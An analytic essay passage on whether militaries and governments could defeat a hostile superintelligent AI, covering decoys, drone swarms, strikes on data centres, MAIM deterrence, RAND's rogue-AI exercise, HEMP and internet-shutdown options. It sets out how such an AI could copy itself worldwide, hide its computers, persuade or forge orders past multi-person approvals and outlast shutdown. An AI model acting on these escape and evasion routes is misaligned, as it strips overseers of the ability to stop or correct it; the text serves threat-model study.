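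Finally, the enemy will try to make all this worse through deception. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) expect AI to help hiders at least as much as finders, through automated deception planners they call "fog of war machines". The January 2026 RAND report, which Geist co-wrote, develops the idea. According to ScienceBlog, such a machine would direct decoys, generate false radio traffic, move troops when no satellite was overhead, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. Talented amateurs did this kind of work in bursts during the Second World War, but an AI could do it continuously and everywhere.

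The hider also starts with better information. It knows its own forces and can test a deception on a simulated enemy before using it. The finder has to learn what a real launcher looks like from what it can observe, and Geist and Blumenthal point out that the hider can corrupt those observations by adding fake features to its genuine radio signals. Lin adds that hiders have kept adapting in the past. For example, when radar exposed bombers, their crews flew low and used jamming.

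These arguments work best when the hider's own records are secure. An AI that could read an army's fuel delivery records could tell real launchers from decoys without relying on their appearance, because decoys need little fuel. It also wouldn't have to know everything, since it could choose plans that don't depend on what it can't predict, as a reply to the LessWrong post *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out.

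### Looking twice at the same decoys

Suppose an army has 20 real missile launchers and 980 decoys. An AI searches for the launchers with a sensor that flags 95 percent of real launchers and only 5 percent of decoys. It flags 19 real launchers and 49 decoys. Only about 28 percent of the flagged objects are real, even though the sensor is good, because there are so many more decoys than launchers.

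A second look can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first look's. It then flags about 18 of the 19 launchers again but only two or three of the 49 decoys, which raises the share of flagged objects that are real launchers to 88 percent. But if the same decoys fool the sensor again, perhaps because they have the right shape and a warm engine, all 49 stay on the list and the AI gains almost nothing.

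| Search | Real launchers on the list | Decoys on the list | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Two looks with independent errors, both must flag | 18 | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| Two looks, the same decoys fool both | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Five looks with independent errors, at least three must flag | 20 | 1 | 95% |

Watching a place continuously therefore helps only as far as the errors are independent. An AI could make its errors more independent by using different kinds of sensor. A wooden decoy launcher may fool a camera but not a radar, and one that fools both may leave the wrong tracks in mud. Each new kind of sensor forces the hider to build more expensive decoys. Extra copies of the AI would help much less. Copies that use the same image-recognition software will tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand could be little better than one at spotting a well-made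 fake. An alliance of armies with different software might be better at this, unless the AI trained a variety of models.

Decoys also protect an army much better against expensive weapons than against cheap ones. Even the single look cuts the number of possible targets from 1,000 to 68. Attacking all 68 with $1 million missiles costs $68 million, or about $3.6 million for each real launcher. With $50,000 drones, it costs $3.4 million, or about $180,000 per real launcher, if every drone gets through. An AI with enough drones might therefore attack all 68 without taking a second look.

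An AI that is hiding its computers doesn't need to build decoys, because every ordinary data centre already looks like one of its own.

### What NP-hardness does and does not show

According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report concludes that because fusion is NP-hard, no amount of processing power guarantees an answer fast enough to matter. That is true, but an army rarely needs a guarantee. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another LessWrong post, argues that such results have no practical bearing on the limits of AI. They concern methods that must solve every possible case of a problem exactly, including cases that never come up.

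Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, but in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest.

Lin, who greatly admires Geist's book, concedes that the battles commanders actually face may be much easier to compute than the worst possible one, and that an approximate answer often takes far less work than a perfect one. Some approximate methods also guarantee a limit on how bad the answer can be. If the best search route for a group of drones takes five hours, a method guaranteed to come within a factor of two will find one that takes no more than ten.

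The military problem differs from route planning because an opponent can deliberately make it harder. Geist and Blumenthal warn that a hider could exploit flaws in approximate methods to make them produce wrong answers. I still expect this to be difficult in practice, because the hider has to create a hard case with real vehicles and radios in a real landscape, while guessing which software the finder uses.

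So NP-hardness by itself is a weak reason to think a superintelligence couldn't find an army. A shortage of data is a much stronger one. If a launcher and a decoy produce identical readings on every sensor the AI has, it can't tell them apart even with unlimited computing time. It would need more information, which it could get by flying another sensor over them, recruiting somebody who knew, or breaking into the right computer.

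### Whether submarines and mobile missiles can still hide

Nuclear-armed states rely on hiding more than anyone else does. An attacker that can't find all of its enemy's nuclear weapons can't destroy them all, so it has to expect retaliation, according to *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that AI threatens this deterrent because it is very good at finding patterns in satellite images and underwater sound.

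Lin quotes Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control negotiator, who thinks that sensors everywhere, combined with AI analysis, may expose even mobile missiles and submarines. Other specialists point out that AI could learn the routines that determine where launchers go when they leave their bases. I find this more persuasive than the general claim about better sensors, because a crew that always waits in the same few forests, however well camouflaged, is easier to find than one that parks at random.

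War on the Rocks, a US website on military strategy, has called such expectations exaggerated, citing the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. The coalition controlled the air and had far better information than Iraq, but the US Air Force's own survey later found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers, rather than decoys, lorries or other objects that looked like them.

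Aircraft hunting for missile launchers did much better in 2026 than in 1991. Iran's missile fire fell sharply as American and Israeli aircraft destroyed its launchers, though part of the drop may have come from Iran saving missiles.

A disarming nuclear strike would have to perform even better. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, and an average of 2.5 survive. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a success rate of 99.9 percent per launcher, and it has to strike them at nearly the same time. Missile defences might stop a few survivors. Scharre calls a successful disarming strike "super unlikely", because the attacker would need to know where every mobile missile was in real time and be confident enough in that information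 to act on it.

He is more worried that governments will feel vulnerable anyway. They may build more missiles, as he thinks China has done partly in response to American technology, or plan to launch at the first warning. If that fear led two nuclear states to attack each other, a hostile AI could benefit without finding any submarines.

The AI might also accept a risk of failure that no government would, if it has no cities to lose. One surviving submarine can destroy a country's largest cities, so even a government that is 95 percent sure of success has good reason to hold back.

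### What a swarm can do

Finding a target is useful only if enough weapons reach it in time. Armies organise people into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. Scharre compares the problem to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. Human teams would need an entirely new way of organising themselves, but robots could continuously work out which robot should go for which ball. A swarm that lost some drones could also restore its communications by rerouting messages through the others, and mines could move to close a gap in a minefield.

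To see the advantage, suppose 100 drones attack 50 targets, and each drone has an even chance of destroying the target it attacks.

| How the drones choose | Targets left, on average |
|---|---|
| Each picks a target at random | 18 |
| A planner assigns two drones to each target before launch | 12 or 13 |
| Each drone attacks a target that earlier drones have failed to destroy | 2 |

Drones that choose targets at random waste many attacks on ones that others have already destroyed. It would take about 320 of them to leave only two targets standing, so good coordination helps more than tripling the number of drones would. However, the drones in the last row have to attack one after another, see the results and tell the others.

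In the same interview, Scharre expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, and Russia's antennaless drone is already an example. He expected armies to start using small swarms in 15 to 20 years, and thought it might take 30 or 40 before large-scale fighting became too fast for people to manage. He thinks the main obstacle is adoption, since armies are slow to buy new equipment and slower to change how they fight. His longer forecasts depend on the habits of human armies, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a hostile AI could use swarms.

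People still fly most drones in Ukraine separately, so they are far from being a swarm. The most advanced public test involved only two aircraft. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reported that on 26 October 2026 two FQ-44A Fury uncrewed jets flew coordinated air-combat manoeuvres under the control of an AI program called Hivemind. This was the first time the US Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft had done so. Coordinating two expensive jets over a test range is quite different from coordinating 10,000 cheap drones under enemy fire.

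### What tests of AI pilots have found

AI pilots have improved quickly at flying a single aircraft. In 2020 a program built by a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced US fighter pilot five to nothing in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program was given its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft would have. AI agents later flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights in the air against a crewed jet, but DARPA declined to say who had won.

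By 2024 the US Air Force trusted the AI-controlled X-62A enough to put its civilian head, Frank Kendall, on board. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes it pursuing a crewed jet at more than 550 miles (885 kilometres) an hour. DARPA has since moved the work from that one special aircraft to a group of standard F-16s fitted with autonomy kits (DARPA, 2026). A person still supervises the AI in flight.

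AI now routinely flies mock dogfights between aircraft within sight of each other, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA's next step is combat at longer range, which depends much more on sensing. At close range the AI mainly has to outmanoeuvre an opponent it can see, while at long range it has to decide what a faint radar echo is, whether to reveal itself by using its own radar, and when to fire.

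Tests of this harder work have begun. In August 2026, the X-62A used an infrared sensor to steer itself into position to intercept a real T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). AI agents trained in simulation are also flying Sweden's Gripen E fighter in long-range combat trials, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*. In July, a US uncrewed aircraft fired a real air-to-air missile (Udinmwen, 2026, *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions*).

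These tests leave little doubt that software can fly a fighter well, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would cope with an enemy trying to fool it, because the testers chose the opponents and the rules. Scharre expects systems that do well in peacetime testing to do worse in war, since they tend to fail badly in situations that differ from their training. A hostile AI much more capable than today's systems might adapt better, but it too would have little experience of real air combat.

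### How much speed is worth

AI can shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it. Scharre says the US Army has needed hours to get targeting information from a satellite image to its artillery, and that it wants to cut this to minutes. But missiles and aircraft still take time to travel. He expects an exchange of missiles between major powers to last several hours even if machines make the decisions, and the fastest ground invasion to take days.

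Suppose a launcher spends 30 minutes at each site, and a drone spots it at a random moment during the stay. If commanders take 12 minutes to decide and the missile takes 8 minutes to arrive, the missile gets there in time in a third of cases. An AI that decided instantly would raise this to 73 percent, the most that faster decisions could achieve, because the missile would still take 8 minutes to arrive. If the crew then started leaving every site within 8 minutes, the missile would always arrive too late, but the crew would struggle to rest.

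Speed matters most in defence against incoming weapons and in cyberattacks, where Scharre says digital infrastructure has failed within seconds. Human defenders can automate too, as navies have done with missile defence. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. An army facing such competitors may feel it has to let its own machines act without human approval.

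People sometimes catch mistakes that a machine would act on. In 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, didn't fully trust the system and thought a real attack would involve far more than five, so he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. A modern AI might well reason as Petrov did, but Scharre doubts that anyone could test how reliably it would do so, because there are no real surprise nuclear attacks to test it on. A hostile AI would also know that faster defences would be easier to trick into firing at the wrong thing.

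### Why commanders can't decide everything from the centre

According to ScienceBlog, the RAND report predicts that armies will keep *mission command*, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. It expects this to continue, rather than one commander directing every unit or every drone deciding for itself, because information is scarcer than brainpower. A headquarters may know that an enemy column is coming from 50 kilometres away, while only the platoon on the spot knows that the road in front of it has flooded. AI helps both reason better, but it doesn't give either the information the other has.

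A second reason is that headquarters draw missile attacks. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) quotes a US general who called Ukraine "the graveyard of command posts". The experts it consulted thought AI would be most useful to junior leaders acting on their own initiative, but that commanders would be tempted to use it to micromanage. In a fictional example from *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, a Ukrainian officer uses a short AI summary to have a suspected artillery position destroyed while analysts at headquarters are still going through the full data.

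Copies of a single AI would avoid some of these problems. Human leaders have to explain what they want, check that subordinates have understood, and worry about whether they will obey. Copies with the same training and goals could skip most of that. Each could also make a good guess at what the others would do, without asking them. And if missiles destroyed the server running the campaign, another copy could take over from a different continent.

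But the copies wouldn't all see the same things. If 10,000 drones each sent video at 5 megabits per second, the total would be 50 gigabits per second. An optical fibre can carry that much, but radio links near a front line can't. Software on each drone would have to select what to send, and the copy at headquarters would never receive the rest. RAND's argument still applies to an AI, though less strongly, because an AI could share and absorb far more than human officers can.

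Present-day AI teams also have trouble coordinating. Herding Cats' *The Digital Battle Staff* describes a December 2025 study by Google and MIT researchers, who ran 180 experiments on different arrangements of AI agents. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, teams did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Errors also multiplied as agents passed work to each other, though much less when one agent coordinated the rest. Those models are a year old, and the tasks weren't military. Searching a country for launchers can be split into thousands of separate jobs, so a team might do it very well. Planning a campaign, where an early mistake affects everything that follows, looks more like the tasks on which teams did badly.

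### What jamming does to the copies

Jamming would hurt a swarm most by stopping its members from sharing what they learn. In the example with 50 targets, jammed drones couldn't tell each other which targets were still standing, but they could follow a plan made before launch that assigned two drones to each target. The defenders would then keep 12 or 13 targets, compared with two if the drones could communicate. If the drones chose targets at random, 18 would survive, but copies of one AI wouldn't need to do that because they could agree on the plan in advance and rely on each other to follow it.

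Jamming would cause a bigger problem if the drones weren't carrying full copies of the AI. The best AI models of 2026 run on servers far too heavy for a small drone. A small drone can carry a program that recognises vehicles and steers, but not one that can work out why half the launchers have started moving north. If jamming cut the link, the drones would keep attacking based on the information they had at takeoff, and a clever deception at that moment could waste most of them. Smaller and more efficient chips would gradually reduce this weakness.

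An AI could also put its more capable copies closer to the fighting, on lorries, ships or large aircraft, and control the drones over short links that are harder to jam. Scharre expects armies to keep some people near the front for the same reason. Each mobile control centre would be expensive, and it would have to transmit to control the drones, which would help defenders find it.

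## Shutting an AI down by attacking its computers, power and networks

An AI's most capable copies need large computers, which are much harder to hide or move than drones. A data centre that draws 300 megawatts has its own substation, rows of cooling equipment and usually public planning records. Defenders who couldn't stop all of an AI's weapons might therefore do better to attack the computers that direct them.

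Whether this would work depends mainly on where the AI is running. If it runs in three data centres and people know which three, engineers can cut the power, or an army can attack the buildings if the AI has weapons guarding them. If it has copies all over the world, defenders have to find every one.

A hostile AI could spread from three data centres to thousands fairly quickly, because storing and running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. One server with eight recent AI chips has enough memory to run it. A superintelligence might be much bigger. If each copy needed 1,000 such servers, each would draw more than 10 megawatts, and far fewer buildings could house one.

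### How concentrated AI computing is

Most of the world's advanced computing is in the United States and China. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on about 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power and China had 15 percent. These two governments could therefore send police or engineers to about 90 percent of that computing power. Companies owned around 80 percent of it, so officials would need the companies' help to know what was running on which machines.

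AI computing is much less concentrated by site. Epoch AI estimated that the 500 supercomputers in its dataset had only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so most of it was in places that researchers hadn't catalogued. The largest one listed, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, and companies have built larger sites since.

Suppose an AI runs 3 million copies, with 80 percent of its computing power in 20 large sites and the rest in 480 small ones. If defenders destroy the 20 large sites, 600,000 copies survive. An AI that can double its computing power every three months, by renting machines or breaking into them, will be back to 3 million copies in about seven months. If better security and checks on who rents machines slow the doubling to once every two years, recovery takes more than four and a half years. Destroying the large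 sites is therefore most useful if people also guard the computers the AI hasn't reached.

Chip production is even more concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and three companies make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory they use. Governments could cut off an AI's supply of new chips by closing a few factories, but human companies would lose their supply too, and the AI could keep using its existing chips for years.

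### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it, according to an AWS statement in Fortune (2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider (Tom's Hardware, *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

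The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places water from firefighting did further damage. AWS divides its data centres in the UAE into three *availability zones*, kept separate so that a fault in one doesn't affect the others, and two of the three went offline. Free Press Journal reported that the attack disrupted more than 109 AWS services, and Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the usual methods of keeping cloud services running failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. Iran hit the Bahrain site again later that month.

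AWS at first expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). In September it said it couldn't recover data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers in both countries had permanently lost some data (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). But most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

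These strikes show how hard it is to protect a data centre. The UAE's air defences stopped most of Iran's drones, but the few that got through put large computing sites out of service for more than six months. A large data centre costs billions of dollars, far more than the drones that can disable it. An AI defending its own computers would face the same difficulty.

Software easily survives the loss of a building if there are copies elsewhere. An AI would have such copies, and it would find them easier to make than some large organisations do. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' files. Officials said they had no outside backup because the system was too big, which wouldn't be a problem for a 1-terabyte AI model.

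AWS customers could move their work to other data centres, however, because Iran damaged sites in two countries and Amazon had working ones in many others. If defenders attacked hundreds of sites at once, an AI's copies would have to compete for the remaining machines, and machines were already scarce in 2026. The AI would probably survive such an attack, but with far fewer copies and less ability to run a war.

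### Deterrence by sabotage

An AI project would be easier to destroy before the AI had copied itself anywhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that countries deter one another by threatening to destroy each other's projects at that stage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

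*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it does, it may be able to dominate them, and if it doesn't, the AI may endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would be less likely to start. The paper calls this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

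A country would start by spying on its rival, then covertly sabotage the rival's training runs. If it escalated further, it would openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physically attack the same targets, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary, but they still recommend building large data centres far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

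They also think countries couldn't protect their projects. No existing defence can reliably save an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The owner would struggle to cool it or add more chips later, and hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it.

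RAND's Mazarr replies that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could judge a rival's progress well enough to justify a war, since there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other nervously and might strike by mistake. A country that secretly finished first might also be able to block the attack.

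In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings that are hard to put underground. Most AI companies also have weak security, and powerful states could block their chip supplies for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people would be a fairly clear reason to intervene. They expect this process to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. They also think the danger of war comes from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce that danger. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, however, concludes that the proposal in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

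Part of this disagreement is about what an attacker would need to destroy. An attacker might delay one giant training run by disabling only a few buildings, or the power lines that supply them. Preventing a finished model from running anywhere in the country would require hitting far more than Mazarr's hundreds of targets. Sabotage is therefore much more promising against an AI still in training than against one that has escaped.

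Deterrence also works on governments, which can decide that a project isn't worth the risk, but threatening an AI's former owners does nothing to stop it once it has escaped. Cyberattacks would become less reliable if the AI were better at hacking than the people attacking it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree not to fortify their data centres, while Mazarr wants the United States to hide, spread out and harden its AI computers so that no enemy can destroy them in a surprise attack. Mazarr's advice makes sense against a foreign government, but it would make a hostile AI running on those computers much harder to shut down. Governments may already be moving towards fortification. After Iran's strikes, the UAE began considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

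### What officials did in RAND's robot insurgency

Governments can attack an AI's computers only after they work out that an AI is the enemy. Smith and colleagues tested this in their robot insurgency exercise, which they ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

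The players first learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
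| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

They couldn't do all of these at once, because China would be unlikely to help them lock down the world's networks the day after they sent the navy towards Taiwan. Waiting for proof would also have been dangerous. In the exercise, confirmation that AI agents were responsible came a week later, after the agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. An AI that started in ten data centres and doubled that number every day would be in 1,280 after a week.

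The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, including strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what to unplug first. They also doubted that the government could carry out a large, coordinated shutdown, since companies own most of the machines and many robots come from abroad.

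Once they knew they were facing an AI, all four groups wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four wanted China's cooperation and said a private channel for discussing a rogue AI should exist before a crisis. Players in one session pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the networks they needed to contact anyone. Others argued over whether to ask the public to destroy risky machines, since people might also wreck equipment the government needed.

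Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. The exercise is therefore fairly good evidence about what the US government would lack in such a crisis, but weaker evidence about whether a shutdown could succeed. Many players thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible, but RAND had written a scenario in which the AI was already everywhere.

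### High-altitude electromagnetic pulse

RAND's later paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take in that situation, alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so its conclusions don't apply to an AI in a few known buildings.

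The most destructive option is a *high-altitude electromagnetic pulse* (HEMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere that can damage electronics over a wide area. People often suggest it as a last resort, though it isn't a conventional defence. The pulse creates a sudden voltage in wires and circuits, which is higher in longer wires. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, it would put 500 volts across a conductor 1 centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components.

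Buildings provide some protection, however. Metal walls without windows can reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, which would leave 50 volts across the same conductor. Many large data centres are built rather like this, and modern electronics usually have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks nobody could know how much damage the pulse would do without setting off a bomb. Larger bombs wouldn't help much, because the pulse stops getting stronger above a certain explosive power.

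One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 square kilometres receive at least 75 percent of the peak strength. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that level would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the upper atmosphere and weakens the next pulse. Nobody knows how long the gaps would need to be, and the AI could use them to respond.

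The harm to people would be enormous. The explosions could damage power grids, telephone networks and computers across whole countries, including those needed to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or protected backups, the attack could leave it stronger than its enemies. Other nuclear-armed countries might also mistake the launches for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

Vermeer concludes that using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) may not be viable. It would make sense only if the AI threatened the survival of the government or humanity, and if the pulse damaged the AI more than it harmed people. The United States might have enough suitable weapons to attack a limited number of known sites, but cutting off those sites' electricity would do far less damage to everyone else.

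### Shutting down the internet

A worldwide internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new computers and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

The first would interfere with *routing*, the system networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew this information together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all these companies, most of which are probably based abroad. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

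The second would disable the *domain name system*, which converts website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the more practical approach. However, stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, because software needs the names much less than people do.

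The third would physically disconnect cables and internet exchange points, the buildings where networks join. There are more than 1,000 exchanges, but disabling the 10 to 20 busiest, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work, so the AI would mostly be slowed down rather than cut off. It could send a 1-terabyte copy of itself over a 100-megabit-per-second satellite link in about 22 hours. Short messages between existing copies would need almost no capacity.

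Shutting down the internet would cause serious economic damage and could disrupt hospitals, power stations, emergency services and armed forces. It also wouldn't delete any copies of the AI. People would have to find them without using the internet, which could hinder human teams more than the AI, because its copies can coordinate with much less communication.

Vermeer concludes that attacks on routing or domain names might work for a time, if the AI couldn't find a way around them. He thinks a complete physical shutdown is impossible with today's internet. Governments could make a shutdown easier by building disconnection points in advance, but they would then have to keep the AI from using them first.

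### Sending one AI after another

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AIs against the hostile one. He describes two kinds, both with narrower abilities and less independence than a general AI.

*Digital vermin*, an idea he credits to Geist, would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the hostile AI. They would have to adapt quickly enough to avoid being wiped out. They would also slow down computers that people depended on and might be hard to remove afterwards. An off switch would help with the clean-up, but the hostile AI might find and use it.

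A *hunter/killer AI* would search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. People could run it on entire data centres, while the hostile AI might have only the machines it could steal. This could be a decisive advantage if an AI's ability depends heavily on its computing power. But the hunter would need to break into well-defended computers and outwit a capable opponent while remaining under human control. Tight restrictions might cause it to lose, but loosening them would risk creating a second hostile AI.

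Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than HEMP or an internet shutdown, though they are still highly speculative. He suggests that governments could layer the three measures, starting with specialised AI, then shutting down the internet to limit the hostile AI's spread, and using HEMP only if everything else failed. The order matters because a shutdown would also make it harder for hunter programs to reach infected computers.

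He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't reliably defeat an AI that had spread worldwide. He therefore gives priority to preventing such a crisis and to agreeing plans with other countries and companies before one begins. Joint planning would make possible the local measures that his paper leaves out, such as isolating networks and cutting power to data centres in many countries at once.

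If governments switched off 95 percent of the AI's computing power on the same day, an AI running 3 million copies would have 150,000 left. Engineers could then erase the machines and restart them one site at a time, if they had clean software and could keep the remaining copies from getting back in. People would lose many online services in the meantime, but most homes and hospitals could keep their electricity. The United States and China would have to act together within days, possibly while each still suspected the other of launching the attack.

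## Keeping weapons and infrastructure out of an AI's hands

Engineers can cut the power to an AI's data centre only while they control the substation that supplies it. Similarly, an AI that controlled an army's air-defence battery could fire it at that army. Conventional defences therefore work only if people can protect power grids, communications and weapons from an attacker far more capable than the engineers who designed those systems.

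### Safeguards built on hard limits

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater suspect that people can devise practical safeguards, which could rest on limits that no amount of intelligence removes. They don't promise perfect protection, and they present the idea as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

Even a highly capable AI faces limits on computation, information and physical action. A 256-bit secret key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tried 10³⁰ of them every second would need more than 10³⁹ years to try them all. An attacker also can't deduce a fact from data that contain no trace of it. And to open a valve that only turns by hand, software needs a robot or a person in the room.

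In Vermeer and Heitzenrater's main example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to read. At first AIvan can only find keys stored on their computers, so they move the keys offline. As they assume AIvan is more capable, they add metal shielding that blocks radio signals, then *post-quantum* cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. By the end AIvan may have discovered new physics, so Alice and Bob use a *one-time pad*, a random key that they use once and destroy. Each layer makes AIvan use more time, computing power or energy, and gives people another chance to notice the attempt.

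AIvan could also bypass the cryptography by persuading Bob to hand over the message. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is never certain to work, and that defenders can require several people to approve anything important. If a site needs three approvals and an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each person, it would get all three 0.1 percent of the time. If half of those who refuse also report the approach, at least one person at the site would report it about 83 percent of the time. An AI that tried such sites one by one would have roughly a 1 in 800 chance of succeeding before anyone reported it.

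If the AI approaches staff at 1,000 sites on the same day, its chance of getting through at one or more of them rises to about 63 percent, and the reports come too late to help. The three approvals also may not be independent. A convincing forged order from the commander all three people obey could fool them together, which would bring the chance at each site back to about 10 percent.

### The Observatory's objections

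The Existential Risk Observatory replied that people have already defeated most of these safeguards. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems had no internet connection. The Observatory sees no reason to expect such an *air gap* to stop a superintelligence when it didn't stop human attackers. It also thinks checking and upgrading the world's defences would take years, which people wouldn't have if AI improved quickly.

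Stuxnet is weaker evidence against RAND's hypothesis than it looks. The air gap forced the attackers to build an unusually elaborate weapon, investigators eventually found it, and Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. Vermeer and Heitzenrater promise little more than this kind of delay and expense, with a good chance of exposure. But most of the expense was expert labour, and AI makes such labour cheap. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have rarely achieved strategic results, and that AI will ease that shortage.

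So how well a safeguard works against an AI depends heavily on whether getting past it takes skilled work or physical access. A network that 20 specialists would need a year to break into is well protected against most criminal gangs, but not against 3 million copies of an AI. Extra copies don't make a hand-operated valve easier to turn, because the AI still has to get someone or something to the valve.

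The Observatory does see one great attraction in RAND's approach. If defences could stop any AI when it tried to do harm, it wouldn't matter who had built it or whether somebody had removed its safety training.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

The first good test of the hypothesis came on 1 December 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Specialists had reviewed the security of its design, and nobody had deliberately added a vulnerability, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models still took over the network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had beaten even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly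 defended network until April.

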